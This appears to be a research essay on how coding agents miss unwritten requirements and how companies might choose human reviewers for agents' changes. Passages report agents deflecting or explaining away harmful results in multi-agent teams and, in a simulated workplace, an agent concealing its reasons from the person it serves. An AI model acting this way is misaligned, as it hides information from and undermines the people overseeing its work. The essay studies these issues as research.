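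Dependency rules were much less accurate. Of the 184 rules that a program could check, at least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. One project's file prohibits the encoding/json library in business code, but 107 imports broke that rule when it was written and 107 still did at the end. Another project prohibits a user interface library that it says it is "actively removing", and the number of imports fell from 132 to 74. Rules like these describe the code a team wants, but most files do not label them as goals.

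An agent working on the first project has one instruction against the library and 107 examples of its use. Ghimire and Damian suggest an experiment to test whether agents in this position follow the text or the code. In the projects' histories, new violations were rare whoever made the change. Of 1,728 commits with signs of an agent's help, 5 broke a rule (0.29%), compared with 9 of 5,752 other commits (0.16%). Fourteen violations are too few to show a difference, and the researchers estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits.

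The study can't show what context files leave out. It covers only rules about imports, and only about half of the sentences stating such a rule were specific enough to check. A program that reads imports can't check organizational rules, such as whether finance approves refunds.

### Whether context files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but neither change was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost of a task by more than 20%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

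The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Following the instructions explains much of the cost, because many files ask for more testing. Repository overviews, which AI companies recommend including, did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python repositories, though it could not rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. The evidence conflicts on whether context files make agents more efficient. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents with a context file finished about 20% faster on average and produced about 20% less output.

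These results are weaker evidence about unwritten requirements than they seem. Many of the original requests in Gloaguen and colleagues' projects were too vague to test, so the researchers had an AI rewrite them as detailed descriptions and generate matching tests. That made the tests fair but put the requirements into the requests, leaving the context file little to add. To test the finance rule, a researcher would need to leave it out of the ticket, put it in the context file for half of the runs, and see whether the code followed it. Most agents would probably follow the rule, since they followed instructions about tools so reliably.

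Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that agents need and cannot find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions. The finance rule fits that advice better than most of what these files contain. The length of the files may matter too, though Gloaguen and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on success. According to research that Ghimire and Damian cite, agents follow such instructions less well as a session goes on.

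### Specifications that come before the code

In specification-driven development, people review a written specification of a change before an agent writes any code. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes one version. People state what they want, and an agent helps turn this into a precise specification with conditions for accepting the result, pointing out ambiguities and conflicts. Once a person approves the specification, agents write the code, and separate agents check the code against it. Because the specification covers a single change, it can address questions too narrow for a context file, such as what happens to a refund already under way when a customer cancels.

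Companies relied on long specifications for decades, and the requirements were often out of date by the time the code was ready. From about 2001, "agile" methods replaced much of this writing with short cycles of work and frequent conversation. Nguyen and Nguyen accept that this made sense while people wrote the code, but it left a lot of knowledge in "conversations and tribal memory", where agents cannot reach it. They argue that agents now write code so quickly that a team can specify a small piece, build it and revise the specification before it goes out of date. The argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment of their own to support it.

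*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a complete specification helps. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. In every task, the client's first request left out important requirements. Two models attempted all the tasks under three conditions, and a task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

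| What the agent had before coding | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The jobs and the models were the same in each row, so most of the failures in the first row came from missing information. This agrees with Chacón Sartori's finding that a full specification repaired incompatible code. But the agent failed more than a quarter of the jobs on average, even with everything in writing.

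Another model had produced the complete requirements from recorded conversations between the client and the freelancer who did the original job, and two people had checked them. The shop has no such record for a feature it has not yet built. If Ana alone approves the specification for the cancel button, it will lack the finance rule just as the ticket did. The finance department can read a specification, unlike a pull request, but somebody still has to think of sending it to them.

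### Searching tickets, chats and past reviews

An agent with access to the company's records can search them for an answer, even if nobody wrote it with agents in mind. If Ben once mentioned finance when rejecting a change to refunds, the agent could find his comment. In Li and colleagues' study, a model extracted enough from old conversations for other models to finish most of the jobs, which suggests that this can work. However, they picked jobs with at least 20 recorded messages, whereas Ben may have told Ana about finance in person, without leaving a record. In Aranda and Venolia's study, Microsoft's records also preserved events better than the reasons for them.

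Old records can also mislead an agent. A ticket from three years ago might still give the old payment provider's limit as the reason for midnight repayments, and nobody corrects old tickets. Even the files that developers write for agents become outdated. One study that Ghimire and Damian cite found that 23% of 356 repositories contained references to code that no longer existed.

Records also contain disagreements that somebody settled elsewhere. The agent might find a sales manager's message promising instant refunds and a later one from finance insisting on approval. Choosing the newer message would give the right answer here, but only by luck. The agent needs to know who had the authority to decide and whether they made a decision.

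Private messages raise a different problem. *Trilemma* (2026) examines how agents in a simulated workplace choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. In one scenario, Mary's agent has to staff a project but cannot see colleagues' private messages about Bob, so it asks Emily, a data scientist, only whether she has time. Emily's agent can read her history, and in one run it accepted the place as a sacrifice to protect two colleagues, though Mary would have seen only an ordinary acceptance.

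Something similar could happen at the shop if finance chose the $500 limit after catching an employee stealing. An agent that could read the messages about the theft might mention it in a pull request, or apply the limit without being able to explain it. Finance could avoid this by publishing the rule and its general purpose, but not the theft that prompted it.

### When agents ask

Asking can supply a requirement that nobody has written down. But the agent has to notice that something is missing and find someone who knows the answer.

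Agents stop to ask questions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and clarified a vague request in 13%. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions. Claude itself sorted these cases, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

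Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested the timing directly. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half of them programming and half database queries. One query, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick, much as Ben's rule depends on what counts as a large refund. The agents could put questions to a simulated person, who answered only if the question concerned one of the gaps. These are the results for the programming tasks, with success meaning at least one correct solution in three attempts:

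| Model | Success with everything supplied | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The scores are so low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed, and the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing, so the results do not measure how often missing information ruins ordinary work. Still, these models, which are no longer the newest, went ahead without resolving most of the gaps. The habit seems changeable, since a smaller model solved more tasks after the researchers trained it to ask better questions.

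Li and colleagues' agents gained far more from asking. Their instructions told them to clarify important details before coding, and a second AI checked that the simulated client's answers were accurate and complete. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models also differed, but it suggests that a company should tell its agents to ask instead of leaving the decision to them. Asking still closed only 62% of the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements for one model, and 52% for the other. Some of the loss came after the client had answered. Across the nine models tested, agents gave wrong answers about 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

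Asking all the questions at the start can also leave gaps unnoticed. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it look at the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent saw the data, so a person reviewing a specification before the work starts would probably miss many of them too.

### Asking a useful question of the right person

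If an agent asked about everything, Ana would spend more of her day answering it than she would writing the code herself. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) therefore tests whether agents find the few missing facts that would change their decision, and uses a program to calculate how much each fact matters. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method for coding agents, writes several versions of a program and asks about the cases in which they behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, and that CONTRA's own method of filtering them did better with all four agents tested.

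Disagreement between versions is a sensible sign of a gap, but comparing them cannot reveal an assumption they all share. If every draft of the cancel button pays the customer immediately, the drafts agree and the method will not prompt a question about approval.

In most of these experiments, one simulated person had all the answers. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) examined what happens when the answers are divided among several people. They tested four OpenAI models on 18 customer-service tasks, such as changing an order. The agent succeeded 83% of the time on average when it had all the company's tools itself, and 74% when it had to go through one colleague who had all the tools and information. When the same tools and information were divided among six colleagues, and nobody told the agent who had what, success fell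 to 45%.

The weakest model lost 63 percentage points between the last two arrangements and the strongest lost 11, which could be chance. Agents usually found the right colleague. In 72 of the 118 failures with six colleagues, the agent had approached the person with the missing information but had not obtained it. Hsu and Lu cannot tell whether the agents asked badly or the simulated colleagues answered badly. They also designed the colleagues never to refer the agent to someone else, whereas a real Ana who did not know about refund limits might say "ask Ben".

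People have similar trouble. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarizes 65 studies in which groups spent far more time on information everyone had than on facts only one member knew. Groups coordinated better when members knew who had which expertise. A list of who is responsible for what might help agents too, and Hsu and Lu propose testing this next. At the shop, a list of file owners would lead the agent to Ben and Chloe, but not to finance, which owns no files.

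### Rewrites that came with a specification

Some of the largest jobs that agents completed in 2026 needed very little of this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

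In a translation like Bun's, the old program supplies most of the specification. For almost any input, the right output is whatever the old version produces, and developers can run both versions and compare the outputs. In the terms used earlier, H(R|D) is close to zero. Bun also had a large set of tests, and *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the Rust version passed 99.8% of them.

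Even here, the tests did not cover everything the project was meant to achieve. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as being "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes", many of which came from memory-management errors. Rust normally prevents such errors, but Vaughan reports that the new code had 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, in which programmers can bypass some of Rust's checks. An unsafe block isn't necessarily a bug, but the old tests do not show how much safer the new version is.

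If the shop had its own software translated into Rust, the agent would hardly need Ben or Chloe. It would also reproduce the midnight repayments and the second copy of every address, because the old program has them. But the old program has never let a customer cancel after payment, so an agent adding the cancel button has no old behavior to copy and no existing test to check against. The rewrites are strong evidence that agents can produce a lot of correct code when they have something to check it against, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can find out what a new feature should do.

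### What each method would supply at the shop

The table assumes that the agent starts with the same one-line cancellation ticket each time.

| Method | Finance must approve large refunds | Support staff must see a cancellation at once |
|---|---|---|
| Context file | Only if Ben has thought to add it | Only if Chloe has thought to add it |
| Reviewed specification | If Ben or finance reviews it | If Chloe or support staff review it |
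| Search of records | Only if someone once discussed it in writing | Perhaps, from old complaints about a slow screen |
| Question to Ana | The agent may well ask about a limit, but Ana may not know | The agent has less reason to ask, and Ana may not know |
| Question to Ben and Chloe | Yes, if it asks Ben about approval | Yes, if it asks Chloe about timing |
| Existing code and tests | No | No |

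An agent might guess the finance rule, but it is much less likely to guess Chloe's requirement. Showing her the specification is probably the most dependable way to uncover it, since she can object to something the agent did not know to ask about.

### Whether writing can keep up

Some people think a company could write down everything important if it made the effort. Agents that had complete requirements in writing did far better than agents that did not, which partly supports this view. Developers also often corrected path claims in the same commit that moved the code, so keeping a description current may take little effort when the person changing the code can see that the description is now wrong.

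Others think writing will always lag behind. The gaps that agents noticed only after opening the database support this view. So do the Upwork conversations, where on average about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged after the first quarter of the conversation, when the freelancer may already have started work. The broken dependency rules don't fit either view neatly, because the written rules were ahead of the code. None of these experiments tested Naur's stronger claim that some of a programmer's understanding cannot be written down at all.

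On this evidence, the shop can write down most of what Ben and Chloe already know, but it cannot list in advance every condition future changes will raise. It would do better to record each answer when someone gives it. Once Ben has explained the finance rule, Ana can add a test for the $500 limit and a line in the context file giving the reason for the limit and a contact in finance. An agent that later works on store credit will then have someone to consult, provided it recognizes that the limit might apply.

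## Who should review and answer for agents' changes

The shop can record the finance rule once Ben has explained it, but somebody has to consult him first. Programmers often did this without being told, because they needed his help or didn't want to break his file. An agent may finish the job without contacting him, so the shop's review rules have to require that he be consulted. They also have to specify who can approve a change on the company's behalf.

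### What the congruence research implies

In two commercial projects, work took less time and failed less often when people with interdependent files coordinated. The effects were modest, and studies of IBM and of open-source projects found mixed results or none. All of these studies concerned people who wrote the code themselves. Applying them to agents takes three inferences:

- The owner of a file knows conditions on its use that the documents leave out.
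- An agent that edits a connected file will not consult that owner unless the company arranges it.
- A request for review can replace the conversations that programmers used to have.

The case studies of missing documentation support the claim about what owners know, and the experiments in which agents asked too few questions support the claim about consultation. The claim about review requests has the least support. A request usually arrives after the code is written, and a busy owner can answer it with one click.

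If all three claims hold, a company should choose reviewers who are responsible for the files connected to a change, regardless of who made the change. No congruence study has tested this.

### Three rules for choosing reviewers

The simplest rule is that whoever assigned the task reviews the change. Ana knows what she asked for and can tell whether the agent misunderstood her. She can also answer for the code later. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended partly on whether an identifiable person would own it after the merge. But Ana can't check for a requirement she has never heard of. If she requested the change from Copilot, GitHub requires someone else to approve it, but that person need not be Ben or Chloe.

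Another rule is that the owners of the edited files review the change. GitHub supports this with CODEOWNERS, a file in the repository that lists who is responsible for which files. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub automatically requests a review from the owners when a pull request changes their files, and a company can require an owner's approval before merging. If a file has several owners, one approval is enough. The shop could list Ben and Chloe alongside Ana as owners of the refunds file, but then any one of them could approve a change without the others.

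Owners also take part in changes to their files less often than the name suggests. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found a CODEOWNERS file in 675 of the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, and the typical file had two rules. They then looked at one recent change to an owned file in each of 162 repositories and found that an owner had reviewed, approved or merged about 40% of these changes. They did not check whether the projects required an owner's approval, and their data end in October 2024, before agents wrote much of the code.

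A third rule calls the owners of the edited files and of every file connected to them by a dependency. Let R be the matrix of who owns which files, D the matrix of dependencies from the congruence calculation, and e a list with a 1 for each file the agent edited. The reviewers are the people with nonzero entries in

R(I + D)e

where I is the identity matrix, which keeps the edited files themselves in the count. Suppose the agent edits only the refunds file.

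| | Checkout | Refunds | Ledger | Support screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e (edited files) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| De (files connected to them) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (I + D)e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying by R adds up the last row by owner. Ana gets 2, for checkout and refunds, and Ben and Chloe get 1 each, so the shop consults all three. The numbers are file counts and do not measure how much each person has to contribute. The formula does not depend on who did the editing, so it avoids the failure of edit-based congruence, which left out Ben and Chloe once Ana's agent did all the work.

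| File the agent edits | Owners of the edited file | Dependency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Ana | Ana |
| Refunds | Ana | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Ledger | Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Support screen | Chloe | Ana, Chloe |

D has to record each dependency in both directions. The refunds file uses the ledger and the support screen, but neither uses the refunds file. When the refunds file changes, a rule that called in only the owners of files the change might break would miss Ben and Chloe, who know how their files must be used.

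The checkout row shows that the rule can miss people whose files are affected indirectly. If the agent puts the cancel button in the checkout file and has it call an existing refund operation, the ledger and the support screen are two steps away, and the rule selects only Ana. Using (I + D)² instead of (I + D) would include Ben and Chloe, but each extra step brings in more people. In the commercial finance program that MacCormack and colleagues measured, a change to a random file could affect 47% of the system through chains of any length, so following every chain would mean consulting the owners of almost half the files.

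Finance is missing too, because it owns no files. The shop can fix this by giving finance its own row in R, with a 1 under the ledger. The dependency rule would then call for finance's review whenever an agent edits refunds. The shop would have to keep this list outside CODEOWNERS or give finance staff permission to edit the code, because GitHub requires every code owner to have that permission.

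Companies have often chosen reviewers who are familiar with the author's work. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta that predicts who will review a change. The time a candidate had recently spent looking at the author's other changes accounted for 34% of the total importance of the model's factors, while having edited the same files accounted for 5%. Familiarity with the author is a poor guide to who should review a change when the author is an agent that submits changes all over the system.

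### Keeping the dependencies up to date

Dependencies may change too quickly for any such rule to work. Cataldo and Herbsleb found new coordination requirements every month, so a yearly list of reviewers would soon be out of date.

But the rule needs the dependencies only at the time of a change, and software can compute them then. *CodePlan* (2023) describes a system that reanalyzes the dependencies around each edit a language model makes and finds the code the edit may have affected. The ownership matrix can also be current. *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (2024) matched the files in each change to components and their owning teams, using daily records of the company's components.

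The shop should apply the rule to the dependencies both before and after the change. If the agent's edit is the first to connect refunds to the support screen, the link that brings in Chloe exists only in the new version of the code. A link that an edit removes exists only in the old version.

Deciding what counts as a dependency is harder than keeping the list current, since the history of changes can suggest false links. *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (2026) proposes running the program's tests, recording which functions use each other, and ranking the results by how close and strong the connections are. This avoids many false links but finds only links that the tests exercise, and the shop has no test that connects its checkout to its sales report. A false link leads to a needless question, but a missing one can cause the shop to overlook a requirement, so for changes to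 code that moves money, the shop could reasonably combine several methods and accept some needless questions.

### More changes than people can review

People who review code already struggle to keep up. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The table shows how respondents compared their current work with their work before AI-assisted coding. The remaining respondents reported no change.

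| Change since AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Authors more often cannot explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Authors discuss the design in advance less | 44% | 20% |

Respondents who used AI to help with reviews did not find it easier to keep up, although most said it improved their reviews. This may be because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI.

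Data from other companies show a similar pattern. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, cite data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. Faros AI found that median time in review rose more than fivefold between each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use, and that 31% more changes were merged without review. Treude and Baltes caution that developers now do some reviews in conversations with agents, which leave no trace on the pull request, so the increase in unreviewed changes may not be real.

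More encouragingly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' open-source pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that 84% had no recorded human review, since that figure includes changes that only agents reviewed.

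The dependency rule would add to reviewers' work. Suppose the shop's agents produce 40 changes a day, ten to each file. If the owners of edited files review the changes, they get 40 requests a day, with 20 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 10 for Chloe. The dependency rule doubles each number, so Ana would have to review every change in the shop. If she can properly review ten a day, the rule would fail within a week.

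Moving reviews to someone less busy helps only if that person knows the code. In a randomized trial covering 28,000 code authors, Rigby and colleagues tested a version of Meta's system for suggesting reviewers that favored less busy people. Code authors accepted the suggestion when that person had reasonable expertise. Otherwise they tended to look further down the list for someone with more experience.

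*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's approval is enough for the vast majority of changes, including new features and bug fixes, and that people should step in when the stakes are high or the agent is uncertain. This would remove most of the burden on human reviewers, and it is reasonable for a change whose requirements are all in the code and tests. But the cancellation ticket looks like an ordinary new feature, and an agent that doesn't know the finance rule has no reason to be uncertain about it. The company therefore has to decide which changes are high-stakes, using knowledge that the agent may lack.

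### Asking fewer people, and asking them earlier

Sorting changes by risk is a popular compromise. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about the future of pull requests. Fourteen proposed giving riskier changes priority in review, but none of the 50 tested whether this improves reviews. If the shop applied the dependency rule to one change in ten and sent the rest only to file owners, it would have 44 requests a day instead of 80.

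Size is a poor measure of risk, because a few lines of code can send out a large refund. The shop would do better to list the consequences it cannot easily undo, such as payments and messages to customers, and apply the dependency rule to any change that could cause them. Finance and support staff should help write this list. Some risky changes will still look harmless. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but would have broken how everyone viewed mail "like 99% of the time", which the team noticed only after the merge.

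Consulting people before the agent writes the code takes less of their time. Ben can answer "What has to happen before we pay a customer back?" in a minute, without reading any code. A plan is also easier to object to than finished work that a colleague is waiting to release. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers already begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the task. But Newman and colleagues report a decline in advance discussion, which suggests that many teams are consulting people less before the work begins. Some of their interviewees explained that AI makes prototypes so quick to build that people try a design instead of discussing it.

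At the planning stage, the agent can draft a plan that lists the files it expects to change. The shop would run the formula on that list, put its questions to the owners, and run the formula again on the finished change. It would then send new requests only to people who appear for the first time in the second result and to anyone whose answer the agent could not follow. The second run matters because some gaps become visible only once the agent is working with the code and data.

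An agent can do most of the searching. It can compute the list, look up the owners, and write each of them a question that names the affected file and the proposed behavior. It might ask Chloe, "Customers will be able to cancel after payment. When must your screen show it?" Chloe would still decide the answer, so the agent should not treat a prediction of her reply as her consent, however often its predictions have been right. It should also pass on exactly what she said, because agents in Hsu and Lu's experiment often reached the right colleague but failed to get the information they needed.

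### When consultation becomes a formality

Even when the rule picks the right reviewers, they may stop paying attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects during 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

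Reviewers may have been getting careless, or the agents may have been getting better. Yu and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because approval was more closely related to each person's experience than to the date. If better agents were the whole cause, the date should have mattered more. But the study didn't measure code quality, and someone who has learned which mistakes an agent makes may need fewer comments to review its work well.

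Asking several people at once to review a change is also risky, because each can assume that someone else will check it. At Meta, authors often assigned a review to a whole team. Rigby and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 12,500 authors in which the system also named one likely reviewer from the recommended candidates. Reviews took 11.6% less time, with no sign that reviewers spent less time examining the code. This supports asking Ben and Chloe by name, although the trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more mistakes.

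AI agents have a similar problem when they work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to trade one against the other. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

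With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, software written by a team of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How well a model works alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

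To find the cause of the sepsis result, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Some agents passed the problem to another agent or explained it away. The table compares each arrangement with an ordinary team. It shows how much the arrangement raised the share of cases caught, before and after the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

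| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Gain after allowing for these behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's gain disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by making sure somebody tested the program and fixed what was wrong. The document, a safety specification written by the manager, seems instead to have made each agent more cautious about its own part. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Only the lead and the document together reliably closed the gap on the sepsis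 task. Each helped less consistently alone, and on the news task even the combination only partly closed the gap for one model.

The experiment shows that a team can neglect a requirement that every member has read. It doesn't show that a reviewer can supply a missing requirement, because these agents all knew the safety goal from the start. It also covered only Claude models, and the responsibility explanation was weaker for the news task. Still, the shop has good reason to make one person answer for the whole cancellation change. If it only sends the change to Ana, Ben and Chloe, each of them may check one file while nobody tries cancelling an expensive order.

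### Who can accept the remaining risk

Answering for a change includes accepting the risk that remains after it has been checked. Wang and Liu divide the path to that acceptance into steps. A finished change is only a candidate. It becomes eligible once it passes the company's technical and organizational checks, and the company has accepted it only when the people with the necessary authority say so. Agents can produce candidates and gather evidence, but in this framework only a person or an institution can accept the risk. If the shop switches on GitHub's setting that lets an AI review count as an approval, that approval would be evidence that the change is eligible, but someone at the shop would still have to accept it.

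Wang and Liu then classify organizations by how they distribute this authority. In some, one person can overrule everyone else without changing the company's rules. In others, at least two people or departments have independent authority, and neither can overrule the other. The type doesn't depend on the number of staff or agents. A founder who goes from one agent to twenty still has the final word, while two engineers can have independent authority if each controls an area where the other can't overrule them.

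In the paper's order system example, one authority is responsible for orders and another for payments. If the first accepts the new "expired" state and the second has not yet replied, the change is eligible but must wait. If nobody has valid authority over payments, the change is not eligible, and adding reviewers would not help because the company must first appoint someone with that authority.

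At the shop, Ana can use the dependency rule to work out whom to consult, but not whose agreement she needs. Chloe can explain what her screen has to show, even if the owner may release the change without it. If the owner has given finance an independent say over large payments, finance must also agree, even if Ana, Ben and Chloe have all approved. CODEOWNERS is a poor fit for this case because every independent authority must agree, and it accepts approval from any one owner.

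Permission to merge code is also different from authority to accept its risk. Wang and Liu note that an administrator may be able to merge a change without having the right to accept its business risk, and that a compliance officer may have that right without being able to release the software. They advise comparing the written rules, the technical permissions and what people actually do. If these conflict, the company should resolve the conflict before accepting the change.

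### When congruence becomes a target

A manager who adopts the dependency rule may want to measure it, for example by the share of required owners who approved each change. People would soon learn to raise that number without consulting anyone. Ben could approve every change within seconds, and the score would still be perfect. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees already says of impatient change authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentions a target of three merged changes a week.

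There is no good evidence for any particular target, and the IBM team managed with a low score. A company can use the score to find gaps worth asking about, but should not use it to judge teams. It would learn more by recording what each consultation changed. If questions about a particular link never produce a new condition, the shop might ask them less often. It should be careful with links to rare and expensive events, because a very large refund may still need approval even if there hasn't been one in the past year.

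### A trial of the dependency rule

A large company could test the rule with a randomized trial. Meta's trials provide a model, since they set out in advance which measures should improve and which must not get worse. The company would randomly assign the people who give agents tasks to one of three groups:

| Group | Who reviews an agent's change |
|---|---|
| File ownership | Owners of the edited files |
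| Dependency rule | The same owners, plus owners of connected files |
| Random extra reviewers | The same owners, plus an equal number of owners picked at random |

The group with random reviewers is needed to tell whether an improvement came from following the dependencies or just from having more reviewers. All three groups should use the same agents, documents and tests, and each extra reviewer should get the same kind of specific question.

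Before the trial, file owners and departments such as finance would privately list the undocumented conditions they would enforce. Researchers would keep these lists from the agents and the people giving them tasks. After the normal review but before release, assessors who don't know which group a change came from would check it against the lists. The main result would be the share of changes that still broke a listed condition. Checking before release would also keep the company from paying unapproved refunds because of the experiment. Researchers would have to record consultations in chats and agent conversations as well as on pull requests, or they would miss some of the reviews.

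The trial should also track how long changes wait, how many requests each person gets, and how much time reviewers spend on each change. If the dependency rule prevented a few mistakes but sent Ana twice as many requests, and she gave each one half as much attention, the company might be worse off.

If 4% of changes broke a listed condition under file ownership and the dependency rule cut this to 2%, a study would need about 1,140 changes in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The real number would be higher, because changes requested by the same person tend to resemble each other. People would also talk across groups, so a condition that one owner explains might spread to everyone and make the rule look less useful than it is. Assigning whole departments to a group would reduce this problem but require a larger company.

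If the dependency rule worked better than both alternatives, companies would have direct evidence for choosing reviewers this way. If random reviewers did just as well, the dependencies would add nothing, and a company could ask whoever had time. If neither kind of extra reviewer helped, the shop should stop interrupting Ben and Chloe to review finished code and look for a better time to ask them.
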